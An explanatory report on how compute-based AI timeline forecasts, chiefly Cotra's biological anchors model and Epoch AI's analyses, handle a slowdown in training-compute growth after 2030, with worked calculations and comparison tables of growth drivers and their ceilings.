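# How AI timeline models treat a slowdown in compute growth after 2030

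## What is a compute-based timeline model, and where does growth after 2030 enter it?

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a remote employee. Many are compute-based. AI systems have become more capable as developers have used more computation to train them, so the makers of these models estimate when advanced AI will arrive by projecting how fast that computation will grow. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities.

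*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The numbers are so large that modellers count in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten, so growth of 1 OOM a year is a tenfold increase each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about $2\times10^{25}$ to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is an increase of 1.8 OOMs, or a factor of 67, in a little under three years.

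Growth close to that pace takes money, chips and new ideas, and all three may become harder to get. Many modellers therefore assume that growth slows at some date, often around 2030. The way they build their models determines how much their forecasts depend on the growth they assume after that date.

### From a compute requirement to a date

The best-known compute-based timeline model is the biological anchors model, which Cotra built at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and described in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an impact as large as that of the industrial revolution. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said this would mean the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

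A compute-based model starts with a *compute requirement*, the amount of compute needed to reach a milestone. Nobody knows this amount, so modellers usually express it as a probability distribution over many OOMs. Cotra took the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much compute it would take to train a comparable model using 2020 algorithms. Her central estimate for the brain was about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. She added one OOM, mainly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and then multiplied by the amount of training such a model would need. That amount depends on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), and this range alone moves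 the central estimate from roughly $10^{31}$ to roughly $10^{38}$ FLOP.

Cotra also drew analogies to the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, which gave about $10^{28}$ FLOP after adjustments, and to the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which gave about $10^{41}$ FLOP. She weighted the analogies by plausibility and, according to Epoch AI's illustrated summary of her report, assigned a 10% probability to all of them being far too low. She told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

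Next the modeller projects the compute that a developer will be able to apply in each future year. Better algorithms count here too, since a developer who needs half as much compute for the same result is in effect twice as rich in it. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and *effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. (Cotra does the bookkeeping the other way round and lowers the requirement as algorithms improve. The dates come out the same, because only the ratio between the two matters.)

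The probability that the milestone is within reach by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the effective compute projected for that year. Cotra's version gives about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040, as Hadshar notes in a comparison written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

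These are the dates at which someone could afford the training run. Cotra uses them as a proxy for when transformative AI will arrive, but she told Filan they could be too late or too early. They would be too late if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone could train a single general one, and too early if the compute became affordable before the necessary data and training environments existed. She thought this error was considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty about how much compute is required.

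Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has the same structure but derives the compute requirement from neural scaling laws instead of from brains. These laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and the compute used to train it. The model combines the requirement with projections of investment, hardware and algorithms to produce a probability for each year.

### The drivers, and why their growth multiplies

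*Spending on the largest run* is the sum a developer pays for the compute in its most expensive training run. It has done most of the work so far: Epoch AI attributes the larger part of the growth in training compute since 2010 to it. *Hardware price-performance* is the FLOP that one dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. Together these give training compute, and algorithmic progress turns training compute into effective compute:

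$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic gain}$$

The spending term includes two further drivers, the length of the run and the share of the developer's chips given to it. A developer that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long does twice the computation. Developers also divide their chips between the final training run, the smaller research runs that make up their *experiment compute*, and serving customers. They can raise training compute without buying more chips by moving some from the other uses to the final run.

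Both have limits. The share cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Growth from either is therefore temporary, even if money and chips remain available.

The drivers multiply together, so their yearly growth factors do too. If spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP as the year before, training compute triples. Modellers work in OOMs because logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so they can add up the OOMs each driver contributes in a year.

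Epoch AI has done this calculation for the largest models since 2018, using physical factors instead of financial ones. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips in a run by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. Together these multiply to 3.65 a year, or 0.15 + 0.23 + 0.18 = 0.56 OOMs. (Epoch AI's direct estimate for training compute is somewhat higher, at 4.17 a year, because the data on each component cover different sets of models. Among the models with data on all three components, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, which does not differ significantly from the direct estimate.) If run length hits its ceiling and the other two factors keep growing at the same rates, compute growth falls by about a third, to 0.38 OOMs a year, or a factor of 2.4.

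### A small example

If a milestone needs 6 OOMs more effective compute than developers have today, and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, developers will have enough in six years. That growth rate is close to the recent pace once algorithmic progress is included.

If growth instead halves after year three, developers have covered 3 OOMs by then, and the remaining 3 take six more years at half an OOM a year. The gap closes in nine years instead of six.

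A less demanding milestone is delayed less. One that needs 4 OOMs arrives after five years instead of four, and one that needs 2 arrives on schedule because developers reach it before growth slows. The more OOMs a milestone still needs when growth slows, the longer the delay.

When the requirement is uncertain, slower growth after 2030 delays only the part of the distribution that developers have not reached by then. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12 OOMs above today's level, its midpoint is the 6 OOMs of the example. The milestone then has a 10% chance of being within reach a little after year one, with or without the slowdown. The slowdown moves the 50% date from year six to year nine, and the 90% date from about year eleven to nearly year nineteen. If a modeller thinks the requirement is close, growth after 2030 may barely affect the forecast. With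 a distribution as wide as Cotra's, much of the probability lies beyond what five years of growth could reach, so the forecast depends heavily on the later assumptions.

Price-performance, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend have not always received attention in proportion to their importance. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* relays Cotra's remark that she spent relatively little time forecasting them and most of her time on the compute requirement.

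### Slowdown and plateau

A driver's *break* is the date when it departs from its past trend. Different drivers can have different breaks, so a model may put the break for run length in 2027 and the break for spending in the 2030s.

In a *slowdown*, growth continues after the break at a lower rate, as in the example above. One has probably happened already. Epoch AI finds that growth in frontier training compute slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, though the date and size of the change depend on how one fits the data. Compute still rose by several orders of magnitude over the following years.

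A *plateau* is a narrower assumption, that spending stops rising as a share of GDP. Compute still grows, because the economy grows and each dollar buys more FLOP each year. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years and the economy grows by 3% a year, training compute under a plateau rises by about 36% a year, or tenfold every seven and a half years. That is much slower than the recent trend, but over several decades it adds up to several OOMs.

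Better algorithms add to this and can soften the effect of a spending plateau. In the example with a gap of 6 OOMs, assuming half of the yearly OOM comes from training compute and half from algorithms, effective compute grows by about 0.63 OOMs a year if spending plateaus after year three and algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The gap then closes before the end of year eight, sooner than in the first version of the example, where total growth halved.

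This result assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, the same plateau would push the date past year fourteen.

### Where the models part ways

The main families of models differ in two choices. One is whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in compute does. The other is whether growth is *exogenous*, meaning that the modeller fixes it in advance, or *endogenous*, meaning that it is calculated from the model's own state. If spending is exogenous, it follows a set curve for the coming decades, whatever AI achieves along the way. In an endogenous model, AI that earns money or speeds up research feeds back into the growth of compute. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of Cotra's report, gives this feedback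 as one reason her dates might be too late. AI that falls well short of transformative could still bring in a lot of cash and help researchers make compute cheaper, and both would bring forward the training run that produces transformative AI.

The biological anchors model and related models, such as the Direct Approach, treat growth as exogenous. The modeller sets separate curves for spending, price-performance and algorithms, so a change in one trend does not affect the others.

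Economic takeoff models also compare compute with the requirement over time, but they do so within a model of the whole economy, where investment in chips and research depends on how much AI is already earning or automating.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, projects the compute of a leading developer and then estimates how much AI itself speeds up that developer's research. Its central milestone is the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI that fully automates a leading developer's coding. Such models allow for a *software-only singularity*, a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress driven by better algorithms, without more compute. If that happened before compute growth slowed, a later shortage of chips would matter much less.

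The fourth family has one member so far, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It uses a measured quantity, the *time horizon*, rather than a requirement for one distant milestone. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements. The paper treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute and assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, because AI labour cannot substitute for compute. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute.

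## Why do modellers expect compute growth to slow, and by how much?

The compute used in the largest training run is currently growing faster than the number of chips one developer can use, which is growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. That cannot last, because a training run cannot use more chips than its developer has, and a developer cannot use more than exist. Modellers therefore have a reason to expect a slowdown even if chip production keeps growing at its present rate. They also have reasons to doubt that chip production, power supply and investment will keep growing as fast as they do now.

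### Growth rates at the end of 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown by about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4.

The most recent part of this trend rests on little data. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and more than a year later Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known, although growth of 5x a year would have produced one about six times as large by then. Developers may have slowed down, or they may have stopped publishing the details that outsiders need to estimate compute. Epoch AI has few figures for closed frontier models after early 2025, so the lack of a larger known run is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

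A developer's compute stock is all the chips it can use for research, training and serving customers, whether it owns or rents them. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so power capacity tripled each year. Computing capacity grew faster, by about 4x a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed) in those two years.

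In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year and OpenAI's at 3x. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Global AI compute grows more slowly than either. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips rose by about 3.3x a year from 2022 to the start of 2026. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown by only about 2.5x a year since 2024, after roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply raised demand for the H100. If additions grow at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at that rate too, so its growth should be slowing towards 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 already reports growth of 2.6x over the past year.

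Additions may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this further slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

### How long can developers outgrow the world's chip supply?

Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a while because each run uses only a small share of them. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed AI capacity while it ran, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind. If training compute grows by 4.5x a year, run length stays the same and installed capacity grows by 2.3x a year, the rate Epoch AI used, that share roughly doubles every year and reaches 100% in about five and a half years. The limit comes earlier in practice because no developer has all the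 world's chips.

Developers' own share of the total is larger, so they have less room to grow faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. It gives the example of two companies that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If four or five companies grew at that pace, they would run out of room sooner.

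From then on, leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world produces it. Epoch AI calculates that continued growth of 4x a year would require AI capital expenditure to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. That expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. If it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

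Even if spending stopped growing, compute would keep growing for years, because each year's spending would add new chips to those already working in data centres.

### The limit on the length of a run

Epoch AI fitted a trend in run length to 38 frontier language models released after 2020 and found growth of 1.4x a year.

The limit of about nine months comes from a trade-off. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the chips and algorithms of that day. If it waits, it starts with better ones but has less time left to use them. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous yearly rate $g$, and the developer wants the most effective compute by a deadline $D$, it chooses the start date $t$ that maximises

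$$e^{gt}\,(D-t),$$

and the best run length is $D-t = 1/g$. Epoch AI uses algorithmic progress of 3x a year and price-performance growth of 1.35x a year. Their product is 4.05, so $g=\ln 4.05\approx1.4$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's median, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend in run length reaches it in May 2027, but the interval for that date is wide, from August 2025 to September 2029.

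The formula also implies that the limit can change. If algorithmic progress fell to 2x a year, the best length for a training run would rise to about twelve months, and developers could recover a factor of 1.4 in training compute by running for longer. This gain would come once, so it would only partly offset a general slowdown.

Run length may no longer be rising. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. At 1.4x growth a year, it would take more than four years for run length to reach the limit from there. If the reports are right, longer runs have already stopped adding to compute growth, but developers could still lengthen runs about fourfold, once, when chips become scarce.

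Epoch AI adds that developers could make up for the loss by training on more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Compute growth would then depend more on the supply of chips and data centres.

### Lead times

Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, argue that compute growth will slow as the investment it requires increases. Their first reason is that nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore prefer to increase spending in steps of perhaps 10x and see the returns from each step before paying for the next. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

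Each step also takes longer than the one before. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but at larger scales it must buy chips, then build data centres, and eventually pay for new chip factories. A project's *lead time* is the time between planning it and deploying the resulting model. Edelman and Ho estimate lead times as follows.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
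|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lower estimates are based on past purchases. Meta, for instance, took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. The higher estimates are more speculative. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, expected construction of its Arizona factory to take about three years, and Edelman and Ho add time for permits and preparation.

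Lead times rise by four to five years as scale grows from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases, so the modellers estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year. They apply this rule to OpenAI, which they estimate had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing by 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times they expect it around 2035.

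A five-year delay looks too large for this rule. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a factor of 67, or 1.8 OOMs, and one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years, to 2032 or 2033. Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, and a simple version of this does give their date. On trend, each 2.2-fold step takes a year. Suppose each step takes a further year for every tenfold by which the stock has already grown. A growth of 2.2x is 0.342 OOMs, so the time to a trillion dollars is

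$$\int_0^{1.82}\frac{1+x}{0.342}\,dx \approx 5.3+4.9=10.2\ \text{years},$$

where $x$ is the growth so far in OOMs. The 5.3 years are the trend, which ends around 2030, and the 4.9 years are the delay. In this version growth never stops at any particular date. It falls gradually, to about 1.5x a year when the stock reaches $150 billion and about 1.3x when it reaches a trillion.

The delay depends directly on how much lead times grow with each tenfold increase in cost, and Edelman and Ho give inconsistent figures for this. They use a year everywhere except in their discussion of uncertainty, where they say that lead times might increase by "4 months instead of 8 months". In the calculation above, eight months would give a delay of a little over three years, and four months about a year and a half. Their table fits a year better than either shorter figure, since its lead times rise by about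 a year and a half per tenfold between $3 billion and $300 billion, the range that matters for the forecast.

Edelman and Ho also give reasons why growth might slow less than they expect. Better benchmarks or scaling laws for economic productivity might let investors judge returns before deployment. Construction can also go faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a typical project of that scale takes one to two years, and a government programme like the Manhattan Project could speed things up further. Robots might also shorten construction, though Edelman and Ho call this very speculative. On the other hand, growth might slow more than they expect if they have overlooked bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to train enough workers. They are confident that growth will slow but much less sure by how much.

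Edelman and Ho's argument is also about a developer's total compute, not its largest run. In 2025 they thought frontier developers could keep training compute growing by 5x a year for another one to two years by moving chips to the final run. Developers would take these chips from experiments first. By this reasoning, growth in training compute should start to slow around 2027.

So far OpenAI has grown faster than they assumed. They based their 2.2x annual growth rate on its yearly compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. For 2026 it planned to spend $50 billion, triple the 2025 figure. If the value of its compute stock also tripled every year, the same calculation would put the trillion-dollar cluster at about 2029 on trend and about 2033 with longer lead times. This does not refute the argument, since companies committed to much of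 the capacity that opened in 2026 one to three years earlier. Projects that need new chip factories will test it.

OpenAI's own plans point to a mild slowdown. It forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 GW at the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5x a year, after 3x until 2025. (Whitfill and colleagues also base their slowdown on a projection by OpenAI, in their case of its spending.)

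### Lithography and power

Other forecasters start from what the chip industry can physically produce. The *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, takes this approach. It treats extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, as the scarce resource. EUV machines are among the most complex that any industry makes, and Edelman and Ho put their delivery time at 12 to 18 months.

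The team expects growth in global AI compute to slow from 3.4x a year in the past to around 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. Global AI data centre capacity would then rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. The team builds on AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* but expects slower growth than the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 estimated 435 GW by 2030.

The totals are in gigawatts, and the growth rates appear to be too. If the yearly growth factor falls in a straight line from 2.2 to 1.25 over five years, 30 GW becomes roughly 420 GW, not far above the forecast. The unit matters because chips also do more work per watt each year. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 1.3 times as fast as its power capacity. If that continued, growth of 1.25x a year in gigawatts would be nearly 1.7x a year in computing capacity.

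To check that its total is possible, Europe 2031 estimates that the industry will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards. Manufacturers also need some of those machines to make chips for phones and computers, and memory and packaging may run short before lithography does. Europe 2031 therefore assumes half of the machines' capacity goes to AI chips, which leaves 390 to 430 GW.

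This makes 370 GW feasible, but it does not explain why the total should be 370 GW. If two thirds of the capacity went to AI, the ceiling would rise to between 520 and 580 GW. The expected slowdown depends on the number of lithography machines, how much of the chip industry AI can take over, and the bottlenecks outside lithography.

Power is the other physical limit that modellers discuss. *AI in 2030* has AI data centres using 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 in one extrapolation, and a little over 2% in another. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW of data centres, which at full load would use about a tenth of world electricity demand, which averages roughly 3,500 GW. Some of the difference comes from idle capacity and from what each forecaster counts as an AI data centre. Even so, the 30 GW that Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026 would already be nearly 1% of world demand. Either the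 earlier extrapolations were too low, or the later forecast assumes a much larger expansion of electricity supply, which its lithography check cannot test.

Power looks less restrictive for a single large training cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates to a leading machine in 2030 that has two million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 GW. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites reached about 1 GW in 2026. At that pace, a 9 GW site would open in 2029. Developers can also split a training run over several data centres, which reduces the power they need at each site.

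### The case that growth continues to 2030

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI extrapolates current trends as a baseline and asks whether anything is likely to break them before 2030. It concludes that training compute will probably keep growing by 4x to 5x a year, so the largest models of 2030 would be trained with about $10^{29}$ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025.

Epoch AI's endpoint of $10^{29}$ FLOP is compatible with a moderate slowdown, if its estimate for Grok 4 is right. That endpoint is 200 times Grok 4's training compute, and growth of about 3x a year from mid-2025 would reach it by the middle of 2030.

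Epoch AI argues that the usual obstacles need not stop compute growth before 2030. Developers may use up public human-written text by then, but they can turn to images, video and synthetic data. Serving more customers need not take chips away from training, because a better-trained model needs less computation for each answer, so developers benefit from expanding both. Epoch AI considers the limits on power and chip production difficult but possible to overcome until 2030.

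Investment is the largest uncertainty. The hardware for the biggest model of 2030 would cost around $200 billion, and developers would need to keep raising their spending on frontier models by 2x to 3x a year. Epoch AI finds this plausible because AI developers' revenue had also been growing by up to 3x a year and spending plans already matched the trend until 2028. It considers a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy the most credible causes of a slowdown. Growth could also speed up if AI automated a substantial part of research and development.

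Epoch AI published this conclusion in the same year as Edelman and Ho's. The two differ partly because they concern different measures of compute. Training compute can keep rising for a time while growth in a developer's stock of compute slows. That reconciles the two conclusions only until about 2027. For the next three years they disagree, mainly about investors. Edelman and Ho think that investors will wait for returns before each expansion, and that the wait will get longer. In *AI in 2030*, revenue arrives soon enough to justify each expansion.

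Spending in 2026 so far supports the more optimistic view. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during the year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), although some of this pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than new chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that these companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with an earlier projection. Revenue has kept pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

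These figures show that money has not run out by 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2030, when the same growth rates would require several times as much money and developers would have much less of other companies' compute left to take over.

### Each forecast before and after its break

The forecasts measure different quantities, so their rates are not directly comparable. A rate in dollars understates the growth in computing capacity by a factor of about 1.3 a year, because each dollar buys more capacity every year, and a rate in gigawatts understates it by about as much. After this correction, the two most pessimistic forecasts are close. Edelman and Ho's argument implies that computing capacity grows roughly 1.7x a year when a developer reaches a trillion dollars, and Europe 2031's forecast implies nearly the same rate for the whole world in 2031. Both rates are well below the present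 one but above the 1.36x a year that would result if spending plateaued.

The later rates for Edelman and Ho in the table come from the calculation above.

| Source | Quantity | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Timing of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter | 6x | 2.5x | Around the start of 2024 |
| Epoch AI | Length of a frontier training run | 1.4x | None | About May 2027 |
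| Epoch AI | Compute that leading developers use | 4x | The growth of global compute, 2x to 3x on present trends | When developers' share of the total runs out, possibly within five years |
| Edelman and Ho | Dollar value of one developer's compute stock | 2.2x | 1.5x at $150 billion, 1.3x at $1 trillion | Gradual from 2025 |
| Europe 2031 | Global AI compute, in gigawatts | 3.4x | 2.2x in 2026, 1.25x by 2031 | Gradual and already under way |
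| Epoch AI | Training compute of the largest models | 4x to 5x | 4x to 5x | None before 2030 |

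## How does the biological anchors model let spending and hardware level off?

Cotra's biological anchors model gives each driver a growth rate from 2025 onwards and a high ceiling. On her figures, spending reaches its ceiling around 2042 and hardware price-performance in the late 2070s, so the model has no break near 2030. Its one earlier slowdown comes in 2025, because Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before that year than after it.

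### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's projections run from 2025 to 2100. She chose 2025 as the start, according to Epoch AI's summary, because she expected developers to scale up training quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. These are the values of her 2020 report, in 2020 dollars:

| Driver | Level in 2025 | Growth from 2025 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year |
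| Price-performance | $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | $10^{24}$ FLOP per dollar |
| Algorithms | 2020 algorithms | Compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 2 to 5 OOMs in total, depending on the anchor |

For spending, Cotra worked backwards from what a company might pay in 2040, as Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The richest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large. They could perhaps borrow up to half of their market value, and they would grow if AI kept improving, so a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars seemed possible by 2040. The final training run would take between a tenth and a half of that budget, so Cotra settled on $100 billion for it. Cotra based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, the largest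 efforts of this kind that the United States has paid for.

Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020. The model's starting value of $1 billion in 2025 therefore implies that spending grows about 2.5x a year until then. After 2025, the model assumes growth of 1.4x a year.

Cotra's estimate for price-performance is a compromise between an older, faster trend and a slower recent one. She expected some further long-run gains from technologies such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits. She considered the hardware forecasts the most likely of all her estimates to contain mistakes that an expert could point out, and she trusted them much less for years after about 2040.

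For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She chose slower rates because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like this one, but not for transformative AI. She also limited the total improvement for each anchor. Researchers have less left to cut if the compute requirement is already low, so she allowed 2 orders of magnitude of improvement for the anchor based on a human lifetime and 5 for the one based on evolution.

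### When each ceiling binds

Suppose first that each driver grows at a constant rate until it hits its ceiling. The GDP of the United States was about $21 trillion in 2020, so at 3% growth it reaches about $24 trillion in 2025, and 1% of that is $243 billion. Spending meets the ceiling in the year $t$ for which

$$2^{(t-2025)/2} = 243\times 1.03^{\,t-2025},$$

where both sides are in billions of dollars. The solution is $t\approx2042$, when the largest run costs about $400 billion.

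The date when spending levels off does not depend much on the exact ceiling. With a ceiling ten times lower, spending would level off about seven years earlier, in 2035. For spending to level off in 2030, Cotra would have had to set the ceiling at about 0.02% of GDP, a fiftieth of her value.

Price-performance has to rise by a factor of 2.5 million, or 6.4 OOMs, to reach its ceiling. That takes 21 doublings over 53 years, ending in 2078. In 2022 Cotra raised the starting value to $3.8\times10^{18}$ FLOP per dollar, because chips had improved, large companies paid less than the rental prices she had used, and developers were using a larger share of each chip's capacity. From that value, price-performance would reach the same ceiling around 2070.

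Algorithmic progress reaches its limits in between. If the compute requirement halves every 3.5 years, researchers use up 2 orders of magnitude of possible improvement in 23 years. If it halves every two years, they use up 5 orders of magnitude in 33 years. If the anchors with the least room for improvement also improve the most slowly, these limits fall in the 2040s and 2050s.

Training compute therefore grows in three phases. It rises by about 1.9x a year until spending levels off, then by 1.36x a year for more than three decades as chips get cheaper and the economy grows, and finally by 3% a year. The middle phase is what this report calls the plateau, and in Cotra's model it begins in 2042.

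### How the curves taper

In Cotra's model, spending takes longer to double as it approaches 1% of GDP, so growth slows before spending reaches that ceiling. Actual spending would also slow gradually, rather than grow by 41% in one year and 3% in the next.

A formula from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model shows how such a bend works. If $v$ is the value that a driver would reach without any ceiling and $l$ is the ceiling, the model uses

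$$\kappa(v,l) = l\,\bigl(1-e^{-v/l}\bigr).$$

When $v$ is far below the ceiling, the result is almost equal to $v$. When $v$ is a tenth of the ceiling, the result is about 5% lower than $v$. When $v$ equals the ceiling, the result is 63% of the ceiling, and as $v$ grows further, the result rises slowly towards the ceiling without crossing it.

The table applies this formula to Cotra's inputs for spending and price-performance. Her own curves may bend a little earlier or later.

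| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $4\times10^{17}$ | $4\times10^{26}$ | 1.86x a year |
| 2030 | $5.6 billion | $1.6\times10^{18}$ | $9\times10^{27}$ | 1.86x |
| 2035 | $30 billion | $6\times10^{18}$ | $2\times10^{29}$ | 1.84x |
| 2040 | $144 billion | $2.6\times10^{19}$ | $4\times10^{30}$ | 1.74x |
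| 2045 | $397 billion | $1.0\times10^{20}$ | $4\times10^{31}$ | 1.47x |
| 2050 | $510 billion | $4\times10^{20}$ | $2\times10^{32}$ | 1.36x |
| 2080 | $1.2 trillion | $8\times10^{23}$ | $1\times10^{36}$ | 1.15x |
| 2100 | $2.2 trillion | $1\times10^{24}$ | $2\times10^{36}$ | 1.03x |

Growth in 2030 is practically the same as in 2025. The taper has little effect before 2035, and most of the slowdown happens between 2040 and 2050.

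The taper may also explain why accounts of the model give different doubling times for spending. Epoch AI's summary gives two years, while Hadshar gives 2.5 years in her comparison and two years in her account of Cotra's reasoning. Cotra's target of $100 billion in 2040 lies between the $144 billion in the table and the $64 billion that a constant doubling time of 2.5 years would give. With 2.5 years, spending would reach its ceiling in 2047 instead of 2042.

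Growth on this path determines when a developer can afford each anchor's compute requirement. The next table combines each anchor's median requirement, from Epoch AI's summary, with the path above and the algorithmic limits, counting algorithmic progress from 2025. The earlier date in each range assumes that the requirement halves every two years, and the later date assumes every 3.5 years.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Limit on algorithmic progress | Within reach |
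|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 2 OOMs | 2028–2029 |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 2 OOMs | 2038–2040 |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 3 OOMs | 2040–2044 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3\times10^{34}$ | 3 OOMs | 2045–2050 |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 4 OOMs | 2055–2062 |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 5 OOMs | 2080–2082 |

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. Only the lifetime anchor's compute requirement is met by 2030, which fits the 8% probability her model gives for that date. The other anchors depend on compute growth after 2030, so a slowdown then would delay nearly the whole forecast.

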